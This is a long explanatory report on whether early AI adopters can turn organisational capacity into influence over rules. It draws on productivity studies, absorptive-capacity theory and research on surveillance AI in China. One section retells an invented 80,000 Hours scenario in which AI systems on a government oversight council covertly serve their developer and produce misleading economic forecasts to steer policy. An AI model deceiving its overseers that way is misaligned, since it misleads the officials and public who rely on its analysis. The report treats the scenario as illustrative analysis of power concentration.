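# How early adoption of AI can concentrate power: organisational capacity and influence over rules

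## Power, capacity and authority: the argument in five steps

Companies, government agencies and states are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) at very different speeds. Some have reorganised how they gather information, make decisions and carry out work around it. Others have bought a few subscriptions and carried on as before, and these may include the bodies that supervise the fast adopters. One argument in AI governance, the study of how societies should direct the technology, holds that this unevenness matters politically. The argument is that an organisation that adopts AI early becomes better than those around it at gathering information, making decisions and acting, and can then use this advantage to influence the laws, standards and official habits that everyone else later has to follow.

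Here, an early adopter is an organisation that has absorbed AI before its rivals or its overseers. An organisation absorbs AI by reorganising its data, staff, procedures and decision rights so that AI changes what the whole organisation can do. This takes much more than access to an AI system. The early adopter's lead is how far ahead it is, in time or in capacity.

### Power, capacity, authority and influence

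The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), adapt this for AI, defining power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Their definition also covers outcomes that nobody resists. For example, a company that wants a reporting threshold set high exercises power if it gets its way because nobody else in the consultation understood what the threshold meant.

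Capacity is what an organisation can find out, decide and carry out in practice, whatever its legal rights. Authority is the recognised right to make or apply rules that bind others, which both parliaments and food inspectors have. Influence over rules is the ability to affect the content of laws, standards and official practice, with or without authority. For example, a trade association cannot legislate, but it may draft a paragraph that ends up in a statute.

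Organisations often have authority or capacity but not both. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention a small example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). New York City gave businesses an official chatbot that it had evidently not tested enough, and the chatbot told them to break the law. The city had the authority to make and apply its rules but lacked the capacity to explain them reliably through a chatbot.

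Social media regulation is a larger example of how little a regulator can do with its power to sanction if it cannot establish what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor fault social media regulators for acting slowly, and explain this partly by the extreme difficulty of tracing harms to a particular product decision. The cause of a road accident is far easier to trace, and officials were able to revoke the licence of Cruise, a self-driving car company, which helped put it out of competition.

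Companies can be in the opposite position, with influence over rules but no authority to make them. Sarah Myers West writes in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (2024) that AI firms set a self-regulatory tone in the absence of coordinated global regulation. They also used the fragmentation among governments to create their own forums for setting standards, she writes, and these became the de facto centre of governance for the industry. She names no particular forum in this short statement, so the strength of her claim depends on how far outsiders follow such standards.

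Some of the disagreement about AI and power arises because writers define "power" differently. Narayanan and Kapoor define it as the ability to modify one's environment, which is closer to what this report calls "capacity". By that definition, a society grows more powerful whenever its tools improve, and nobody has to lose out. Weber, like Stead and Hobbs, uses the word to describe who gets their way when people want different things.

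### Concentration and its extreme form

Power concentration is a shift of power towards fewer actors. It comes in degrees, and much of it exists without AI. *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an article from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice on pressing global problems, counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections and puts the combined wealth of the three richest men at around $1 trillion. It also notes that power is still dispersed in important ways, with no country earning more than a quarter of world output. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in $680 billion, which is about 0.6 per cent of the world's $110 trillion GDP. This comparison overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it buys to sell, while GDP counts only the value added at each stage.

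Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for the extreme form, all of which must hold. AI must enable a single actor or a small group to acquire power. That actor or group must use the power in a way that severely disempowers a majority of people. The disempowerment must also become entrenched, so that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

Acquisition can happen in several ways. An actor may have the best models, or it may control the hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. An actor may also benefit more than others from AI that anyone can buy, because of what it combines the AI with. Stead and Hobbs give the example of a government that adds AI to an existing security apparatus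 to repress its citizens. Early adoption mostly provides this last kind of advantage. For example, if two ministries have the same contract with the same supplier, one may benefit more because it has changed how it works.

Stead and Hobbs say disempowerment may be political, economic, military or epistemic, the last meaning control over what people come to know and believe. A firm that grows rich by using AI to make better medicines gains power without meeting this condition. A government that uses AI surveillance to harass the opposition, and then loses the next election, has met the condition but has not entrenched its power. Entrenchment would require something like a lasting dependence on systems that only the government controls. Most of what early adopters might plausibly do falls well short of this standard. A bank that tilts the rules on automated lending in its own favour still shifts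 some power towards itself, and that deserves study even if nobody would call it extreme.

### The five premises

The argument about early adopters has five steps.

1. Organisations absorb AI at different speeds.
2. Those that absorb it first see, decide and act better.
3. Their lead lasts long enough to matter.
4. They can turn capacity into influence over rules.
5. Rules shaped in this way preserve or enlarge the lead.

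A hypothetical insurer rebuilds its claims handling around AI two years before its competitors. It detects fraud sooner and prices risks more accurately. While the competitors are catching up, the insurance supervisor starts to write guidance on automated claims. The supervisor has no comparable data, so it asks the industry how such systems work, and the early insurer sends the only detailed reply. The guidance requires a kind of audit record that this insurer's system already keeps. Its competitors must rebuild their systems to comply, which extends the insurer's lead from two years to three.

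In the example, the insurer shapes the rule without anyone breaking a law or lying, and the audit record may even be a good idea. Influence over rules is therefore different from regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry and harm the public. Showing that the insurer's influence harmed the public would require separate evidence.

The claim that early adopters see, decide and act better is comparative, so an agency with mediocre AI satisfies it if everyone around the agency does these things worse. Whether a lead lasts "long enough to matter", as premise 3 requires, depends on the pace of rule-making. An eighteen-month lead is plenty if officials write the decisive standard in that time, but almost worthless if they take ten years and can easily amend the result. Premise 4 moves the argument from business into politics. It is probably the most vulnerable to objection of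 the five, because able and wealthy organisations frequently lose political fights, often to one another. Premise 5 adds a feedback loop. If it holds, a lead that would otherwise have faded is renewed, so the first lead need not be very long.

The argument as a whole is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. For illustration, if each step had a probability of 80 per cent given the steps before it, the probability that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. But the premises are matters of degree, and they may hold for some organisations and rules and not for others.

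### A route without a seizure of power

Much of the writing on AI and power concerns coups, which fall under only the first of three dynamics that 80,000 Hours describes. First, in a power grab, someone uses AI to take control of an existing institution, for instance through military systems trained to obey one official. Second, economic forces could make an actor wealthy enough to influence or bypass institutions that remain formally intact. Third, epistemic interference erodes most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. This can be deliberate, or it can happen because events move too fast for anyone without the best AI systems to follow. 80,000 Hours expects the three dynamics to reinforce one another, and reports that the experts it consulted disagree about which matters most.

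Stead and Hobbs also allow that power could concentrate quietly. In one of their cases, a country or laboratory gains its lead little by little and then reinforces it. In another, an AI developer (a company that trains models) makes its systems widely available but still captures nearly all of the economic benefit because of how the market is structured.

80,000 Hours gives a longer illustration and stresses that it is made up. In 2029 a company named Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists can. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under an oversight council. Apex uses its early lead to obtain three of the nine seats, and it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisors. The president later proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60 per cent of the computing power used for American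 AI. The council generates economic models that predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives are strong enough to seize the council outright but do not need to.

In the story, the council's AI systems covertly further Apex's interests. Even without that deception, the seats, the supply of infrastructure and the council's lack of any other source of analysis would remain. Elsewhere in the article, 80,000 Hours adds that AI advice could favour the company that built the system simply because nobody had thought carefully about how training might skew it. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of likelihood, but it does show that the five premises are compatible with institutions that keep meeting, voting and issuing decisions.

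### Who holds the argument, and who doubts it

80,000 Hours and Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, consider the most extreme concentrations of power. They think automation could concentrate the ability to get things done. Income would move from workers to owners of capital, and small groups with large AI workforces could do what once required the cooperation of many people. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research might get far ahead of everyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about seizures of power, and another piece by Davidson asks whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours article and commented on a draft by Stead and Hobbs, so the agreement among these texts is weaker evidence than agreement among independent writers would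 be.

80,000 Hours calls its own economic scenarios quite speculative and lists reasons why power might stay dispersed, each of which bears on a particular premise. Fear that AI systems will not reliably pursue their users' goals could hold back deployment, which would narrow the differences in absorption. Abilities such as persuasion may have a low ceiling, in which case early adopters would gain less. Competition may keep making better models available to everyone, and automated AI research may speed up progress only a little, so that laggards catch up. People who now have power, including voters and the press in a democracy, will resist newcomers if they can tell what is going on. This last reason counts against premise 4, but it is weak because overseers who lack capacity cannot tell what is going on.

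In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, an American policy institute critical of the technology industry, argues that the boom in AI products has left much the same firms leading the market as two years before: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic with their large corporate backers (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). The report also examines more than a decade of automated decisions in banking, hiring and criminal justice. It concludes that such systems, whether or not they work well, concentrate power among those who deploy them and make it harder for the people being judged to contest the outcome.

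That challenges premise 2 as it stands. A benefits office with an error-prone scoring system decides faster and more cheaply, though no better, and leaves claimants to get its mistakes corrected. The office still gains an advantage over them. *Artificial Power* is an openly campaigning document, and its sweeping claim about deployers would need checking sector by sector, but the mechanism is plausible and does not depend on any future breakthrough. Brennan and colleagues think the outcome is still open. They describe the industry's power as inflated and contingent, and they point to the US government's success in proving that Google holds an illegal monopoly.

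Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known sceptics of the more dramatic forecasts. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity. They expect its effects to take decades, because new methods have to be turned into products, users have to change their habits, and firms and laws are slow to reorganise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that the effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing fast. This long chain of steps gives institutions many points at which to intervene. Their argument explicitly excludes military AI, which is an important gap where states are concerned.

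Narayanan and Kapoor's essay still lists concentration of power among the risks that become "far more important" if AI is a normal technology. They argue that these risks come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, which doesn't require superhuman AI. Narayanan is also among the people AI Now thanks for contributions and feedback on its report.

### If progress slows

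If AI models improved only slowly from now on, the extreme version of the argument would lose much of its support, because it depends on AI replacing most human labour and on one developer pulling far ahead. Even specialists are very uncertain about when AI might replace most human labour. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they did not give a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated until 2116.

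The five premises would not all be affected equally. Organisations would still differ in how far they had absorbed existing systems, and some would still benefit from that difference, though less than if the systems kept improving. How long a lead lasted would depend on its source. A lead based on exclusive use of a better model would shrink, because others would be catching up with a model that barely improved. If the lead came from reorganisation, it would last until others had reorganised too, which could take many years if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of such change. The doubters' main point about slow diffusion therefore gives some support to premise 3.

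Premises 4 and 5 concern lobbying, expertise, procurement and procedure, and they depend little on the next generation of models. Slower progress would give regulators time to build their own capacity, but they would have to use that time. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow regulation is already a problem, even if AI spreads no faster than it does now.

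## Absorbing AI: why access alone changes little

An organisation has access to AI as soon as it signs a contract with a supplier. Its employees may then use the system casually, to tidy an email or summarise a report, while procedures and approvals stay the same. Absorption takes longer, because managers have to connect the system to the records it needs, decide which outputs staff may act on without a second opinion, and move people to the tasks the AI doesn't do. So when an organisation bought its subscriptions is a poor guide to how far it has absorbed AI.

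Many firms use AI only casually. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Yotzov and others of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms reported using AI, but over 80 per cent reported no effect on productivity. Most executives used it for less than two hours a week.

### Prior knowledge

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the standard account of why organisations differ in this respect. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects.

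Suppose two hospitals buy the same AI system for predicting which patients will miss appointments. One has recorded missed appointments consistently for ten years and employs a statistician who knows why the numbers jump every August. It can check the predictions against its records and work out which clinics would benefit. The other has patchy records and no statistician, so it cannot tell whether the system works.

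Cohen and Levinthal also held that an organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees know, because someone has to pass knowledge from the people who follow outside developments to the people who do the work. Consultants can give only limited help, since much of the relevant knowledge concerns the organisation's own routines. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) make the related argument that the laws and institutions a country had before AI affect how it adapts to AI.

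The theory comes from work on industrial research and development, and it may fit AI imperfectly. A chatbot can explain statistics to a clerk who never studied them, so it supplies some of the prior knowledge that users of older technologies needed. But it can't supply knowledge that nobody in the organisation has written down.

### Electric motors and factory layout

Even an organisation that understands a new technology well may still have its work arranged around the previous one. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from them down to the machines. Owners placed machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, regardless of the route materials then had to take.

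Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. They saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then build single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. David linked the jump in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to this late reorganisation.

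Companies might reorganise around AI faster than factories did around electricity. Part of the factories' delay came from the price of electricity and from owners' reluctance to scrap buildings that were still useful, whereas a company that adopts AI rarely has to rebuild its premises. But its approval chains, job descriptions and old databases can still cause delays, as the shafts did in factories.

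### The bottleneck formula

Computer engineers have a formula for this problem, known as Amdahl's law. Let a process take one unit of time, and let AI make a share *p* of it faster by a factor *s*. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p*, and the accelerated part now takes *p*/*s*. The whole process therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

An insurance claim might take ten days, six for paperwork and four for approvals. If AI does the paperwork ten times faster, then *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 10. The claim now takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 days, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even with *s* = 100, the speed-up is only about 2.5, which is the limit for any tool confined to the paperwork, because the four days of approvals remain.

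Suppose the insurer keeps the original tool but lets it settle routine claims within set limits, so that the tool can speed up all but half a day of the old process. Then *p* = 0.95, the claim takes 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 days, and the process is about 6.9 times faster. The insurer has tripled the benefit of the same tool by changing who approves routine claims.

The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the amount of work AI doesn't speed up stays the same. The second assumption is often wrong, because people who draft faster send more drafts to whoever checks them. A more capable tool may also raise both *p* and *s* by taking over later steps. This makes buying better AI harder to distinguish from reorganising, although somebody still has to permit the tool to take those steps.

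### Writing software and releasing it

Software development offers the most detailed evidence, because programmers leave a record of nearly every stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

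The gains shrank at every stage towards a finished product. Among developers who adopted interactive AI agents, which write and edit code alongside the programmer, the number of lines changed rose by 741 per cent and commits (saved batches of changes) by 109 per cent. Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) rose by 65 per cent, and releases of finished software by 20 per cent. Across all types of tool, Demirer and colleagues put the increase at 180 per cent for commits and 30 per cent for releases.

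They attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with more human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At any value below one, adding more of one input has a limited effect unless the other grows too.

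A standard production function can illustrate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If *x* is the amount of code and *h* is human effort, with equal weights and both starting at 1, output is (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. These percentages are illustrative because the equal weights are an assumption.

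Demirer and colleagues derived the elasticity by fitting their model to the shrinking gains, so it describes the pattern but is not independent proof of its cause. Agents may write longer code than a person would for the same job, which would inflate the figure for lines, but the comparison of commits with releases does not depend on lines. The results were also supported by a placebo test, in which developers who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features showed no lasting increase in commits.

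Demand may also be a bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in three of the four online marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which might well be where an early adopter gains an advantage over its rivals.

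### A company that changed its reviews

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one such company, a mid-sized seller of business software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using AI. To account for the general trend, they also tracked colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

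The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, and the main estimate by He and colleagues is a 1.46-fold increase within a developer. The announcement itself changed little. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI, then kept rising as the developer used it more.

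Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by giving much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

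In terms of the formula, the company raised *p* by using AI in a later stage. It is hard to tell whether this was reorganisation or merely weaker scrutiny. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. The changes also grew larger, so engineers had evidently not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues had no data on defects or on how useful the new code was. The company gained speed but may have let through problems that a reviewer would once have caught.

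The size of the gain is also uncertain. Developers chose when to start, and estimates of the average effect of adoption range from about 14 to 42 per cent depending on the statistical method, with one of the lower estimates not statistically significant. He and colleagues regard the company as close to an ideal case because it had unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, so other firms should expect smaller gains.

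### Practice or better models

The two software studies disagree about why gains grow over time. If people improve with practice, an organisation that starts early builds skill that a latecomer cannot buy, but if the models are what improve, a latecomer gets most of the benefit on its first day.

Demirer and colleagues favour the second explanation. They followed programmers who started using Claude Code, an agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, within three weeks of its release. The agent's effect on their output declined and then levelled off for months, even as they gained experience, but rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model. By contrast, a study by He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use even when comparing developers within the same calendar month, which removes any improvement that all developers shared. This finding also has a weakness, because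 productive developers accumulate use faster and heavy users may benefit more from each new model.

Both effects are probably real. Neither study measures well how the organisation as a whole learns, such as how it finds out which changes need a human reviewer. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that firms could form smaller teams and move resources to the late stages of development. Firms have to make such changes themselves, even when they have access to a new model.

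### Who adopts, and who gains

Absorptive capacity implies that some organisations should take up AI sooner because of how they already work. In a study for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, Coyle and colleagues tested this on 1,292 British firms. They compared each firm's management score from a 2020 Office for National Statistics survey with its use of AI in 2023. The score runs from 0 to 1 and covers continuous improvement, performance indicators, targets and employment practices. They left out firms that considered AI irrelevant to their business and firms that were only testing it.

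Better-managed firms were more likely to use AI. In the fullest version of the main analysis, firms at the top of the management scale were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms at the bottom. Few firms are that far apart, and a typical difference in score (one standard deviation, or 0.16) corresponds to about 4 percentage points. Performance indicators and targets were the parts of the score that predicted adoption. The overall score did not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, and it predicted cloud computing less than half as strongly as AI. Among firms with several sites, those that left product development to the sites were also more likely to use AI.

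Coyle and colleagues suggest that indicators and targets help departments agree on what an AI system is for and whether it works. They also mention that firms that already monitor their workers closely may want AI to monitor them more. AI was newer than the other technologies, so good management may matter for any new technology rather than for AI in particular. In the analysis, a firm's management, size, industry, age and region together account for only about 2 per cent of the variation.

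The study does not establish that well-managed firms gain from AI. Coyle and colleagues state that they measured which firms adopt it, not how effectively they use it. The firms that used AI in 2023 had already been more productive in 2020, with an average of £268,800 per worker against £193,500 for the others, so a later comparison would show the adopters ahead even if AI had done nothing for them. In their introduction, Coyle and colleagues also mention faster later growth among adopters, but the summary table they cite has no growth figures.

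*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which 1,719 people answered in May and June. Nearly nine in ten worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one area, and eight in ten said that it made them personally more productive. Yet only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations had moved past the pilot stage.

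Ninety-two respondents, about 6 per cent, credited AI with at least 5 per cent of operating profit and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work flows, compared with a quarter of the rest. This difference fits the formula, but it is weak evidence that redesign raised profits. The respondents judged both the redesign and the profit themselves, and a manager who has overseen a costly redesign has reason to believe in its results. Profitable firms can also more easily afford a redesign. McKinsey has an interest in the finding too, because it sells advice on this kind of change.

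### Paying early without gaining

Buying AI early can therefore add cost without adding capacity, and in some cases it has slowed the work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20 per cent between February and June 2025 (METR 2026). That result is weak evidence about present tools. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 but considers its data unreliable, mainly because more developers now refuse to take part if they may have to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured benefit too small. The earlier result still means that some skilled people who had the tools early were worse off for using them at the time.

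Spending can also grow faster than output. At the company in He and colleagues' study, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose to only 1.7 times their earlier level. The AI cost per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. Although $856 a month is still modest beside an engineer's salary, a fifth of the respondents to McKinsey's survey said operating costs had already limited their organisation's use of AI.

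*Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses* (Poquiz and Nguyen, 2026) describes the productivity J-curve, in which a firm that retrains its staff and redesigns its processes may become less productive before it becomes more so. A disappointing first year therefore does not prove that the money was wasted, but a firm in this early decline can have the same accounts as one that bought the wrong thing. Some of the organisations in McKinsey's survey without any profit from AI are presumably in the early decline, but nobody can yet tell how many.

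These failures are consistent with the premise that organisations absorb AI at different speeds. If every buyer gained at once, laggards could catch up just by buying AI. Because many buyers gain little, the few that manage to reorganise are further ahead of the rest. But the failures undermine any forecast that assumes the first or biggest spenders will be the early adopters.

Large organisations are ahead, at least in deploying AI. In Britain they are 10 percentage points more likely than smaller firms to use it, according to official figures cited by Coyle and colleagues. In McKinsey's survey, 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisation had moved AI agents beyond pilots, up from 27 per cent a year before. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. Large organisations have bigger budgets and more data, but many also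 have older systems, and the age of code can affect how much AI helps. At a single company, He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in codebases begun since 2022. In older codebases the increase was 12 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

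## Seeing: what AI lets an organisation find out

The second premise is that the first organisations to absorb AI see, decide and act better than others. Seeing means finding out what is going on, such as who owes tax, which customers are about to leave, or which supplier has started to cut corners. Governments worked on this problem long before computers, as the political scientist James Scott described in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). His central idea is legibility, the degree to which records describe people and activities in a form that an organisation can read and act on.

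Scott gives the example of foresters in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, who wanted to know how much timber they could sell each year. A natural forest was hard to count, so they replaced it with rows of a single species, which a clerk could tally from a table. The first generation of trees grew well, but later generations did badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood, which kept the soil fertile but didn't appear in their tables. Scott found similar simplifications in permanent surnames, land registers and planned cities. He didn't think records were bad in themselves, since officials need them to run a vaccination campaign as much as to conscript an army.

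### From reading to collecting

In Scott's cases, officials first had to standardise whatever they wanted to record. A census form has boxes because clerks can count ticked boxes but can't summarise a million life stories. Organisations also kept letters, call recordings and security footage, but most of this material was never examined because a person had to read, listen to or watch each item.

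AI does most of the reading needed to find patterns in an organisation's records. For example, a city that records calls to its housing complaints line can use speech recognition to turn them into text, and a language model to note the address, landlord and problem in each call. It can then match the addresses to its property register. An official can ask which landlords' tenants complain of damp every winter, even if nobody had thought of the question when the calls came in. The city can choose its categories after collecting the calls and change them later, whereas with a paper form it had to choose them before collecting anything.

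Images work in much the same way. A facial-recognition system converts each face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from photographs on file. If two lists are similar enough, the system reports a match. This lets an organisation search by name through footage that was once useful only while a guard was watching.

Once an organisation can read its records with little effort, what it can find out is limited mainly by what information it can collect and is allowed to combine. The city still knows nothing about tenants who never call. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that AI adds speed and scale to state surveillance but builds on biometric databases, device tracking and payment systems, many of which are older than recent AI.

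### Populations, users and staff

A state can compel people to supply information, and it already holds tax, border and identity records. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that the use of centralised administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment was one of the features that enabled authoritarian practices. Such features appeared in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. But they selected well-documented surveillance and policing systems, so the six cases can't show how common this use of administrative data is.

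An AI developer's users tell it what they are working on, even though it can't compel them to. Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. The first, in February 2025, covered about four million conversations. Reading them at two minutes each would have taken one person more than 80 working years. A language model summarised the conversations, software grouped similar ones, and Anthropic matched the groups to a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. In about 36 per cent of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks.

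A statistical office would have to run a survey to learn anything so detailed, and respondents would have to remember what they had done. Anthropic also has limited information, since it sees only how people use Claude, cannot tell a lawyer from a student who asks a legal question, and usually cannot see what happens after the user copies the answer into another program.

A firm can watch its staff because their work passes through its systems. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. An AI tool learned from the company's records of past conversations how the most successful agents handled problems, even though those agents may never have written their methods down. It then suggested similar replies to everyone else. On average, agents with the tool resolved about 15 per cent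 more problems an hour, and beginners gained more.

The same records would let a manager rank agents by tone of voice, or compare ten years of suppliers' emails to learn which suppliers give way on price near the end of a quarter. Each supplier sees only its own part of that correspondence. A firm's view is narrower than a state's, but it can be very detailed, and the people the firm watches often can't refuse without losing a job or a customer.

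### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The main causal evidence that finding out more can strengthen an organisation's control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether facial recognition helps local authorities suppress unrest, and whether the companies that supply it benefit.

The researchers took records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and picked out 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province had ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers used software registrations to track what the companies produced.

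Security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the year after police departments bought AI, they hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This change in staffing looks like absorption of the technology, at least in part.

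Because places with more unrest buy more AI, a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder helped to predict whether a given prefecture would have unrest too, and the police don't control thunder. The researchers then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where security agencies had already bought more facial recognition. Leaving out the terms for differences between places and periods, their equation is

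unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather).

Here "weather" measures how favourable conditions are to unrest. If *c* is negative, AI weakens the link between favourable weather and unrest. The basic estimates are 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*, so one standard deviation more AI removes about a quarter of the weather's effect.

Surveillance cameras combined with facial recognition cut the weather's effect on unrest by at least half, but cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest. This fits the idea that footage is of little use until it has been analysed. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies made no detectable difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run places buying more technology.

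The purchases, unlike the weather, are not close to random, so something else that changed along with them could explain part of the result. The basic estimate of *c* is only weakly significant, though it becomes more significant with further controls. The unrest data come from news reports, so if the police kept reporters away from a protest, they would appear to have prevented it. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

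The suppliers benefited too. A company whose first security contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter produced about ten more software products within two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that had received a civilian contract in a prefecture with similar unrest.

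Beraja and colleagues suggest that access to police data, as well as the revenue, helps companies to develop products for other customers. If so, the data that one organisation uses to observe a population can give another a commercial advantage. The division between commercial and government software is approximate, because the program that sorted products by customer was right only about 72 per cent of the time.

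### Selling the systems abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, 250 of them with Chinese exporters and 215 with American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import from China in years of domestic unrest. This pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in trade in other advanced technologies.

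These imports coincided with a decline in the fairness and credibility of elections. The researchers wrote in the Taipei Times (2024) that they thought governments seeking greater control were both importing AI and weakening elections, and that they did not interpret the decline as AI damaging institutions. The data also come largely from companies' announcements, which record that a government bought a system but rarely whether it worked.

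A government that imports surveillance AI may make little use of it if it lacks the local staff and institutions that China has. Carrozza and colleagues think that ready-made systems may help aspiring autocracies more than established ones, because the systems provide a shortcut to capabilities that took China decades to build. But by their own account, China's control also depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which a government can't buy as part of a package.

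They also report that recorded dissent in China has continued to rise despite the surveillance. This is consistent with the earlier study, which estimated how much unrest there would have been with less AI. It means that AI can have a measurable effect on unrest and still fall far short of control.

### When records mislead

People behave differently when they know they are being monitored. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Citizens wear masks, use coded language or leave their phones at home, so a system trained on their past behaviour misses what they do now. In November 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. Employees can adapt too, for instance by splitting their work into smaller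 tasks when an employer counts how many they complete.

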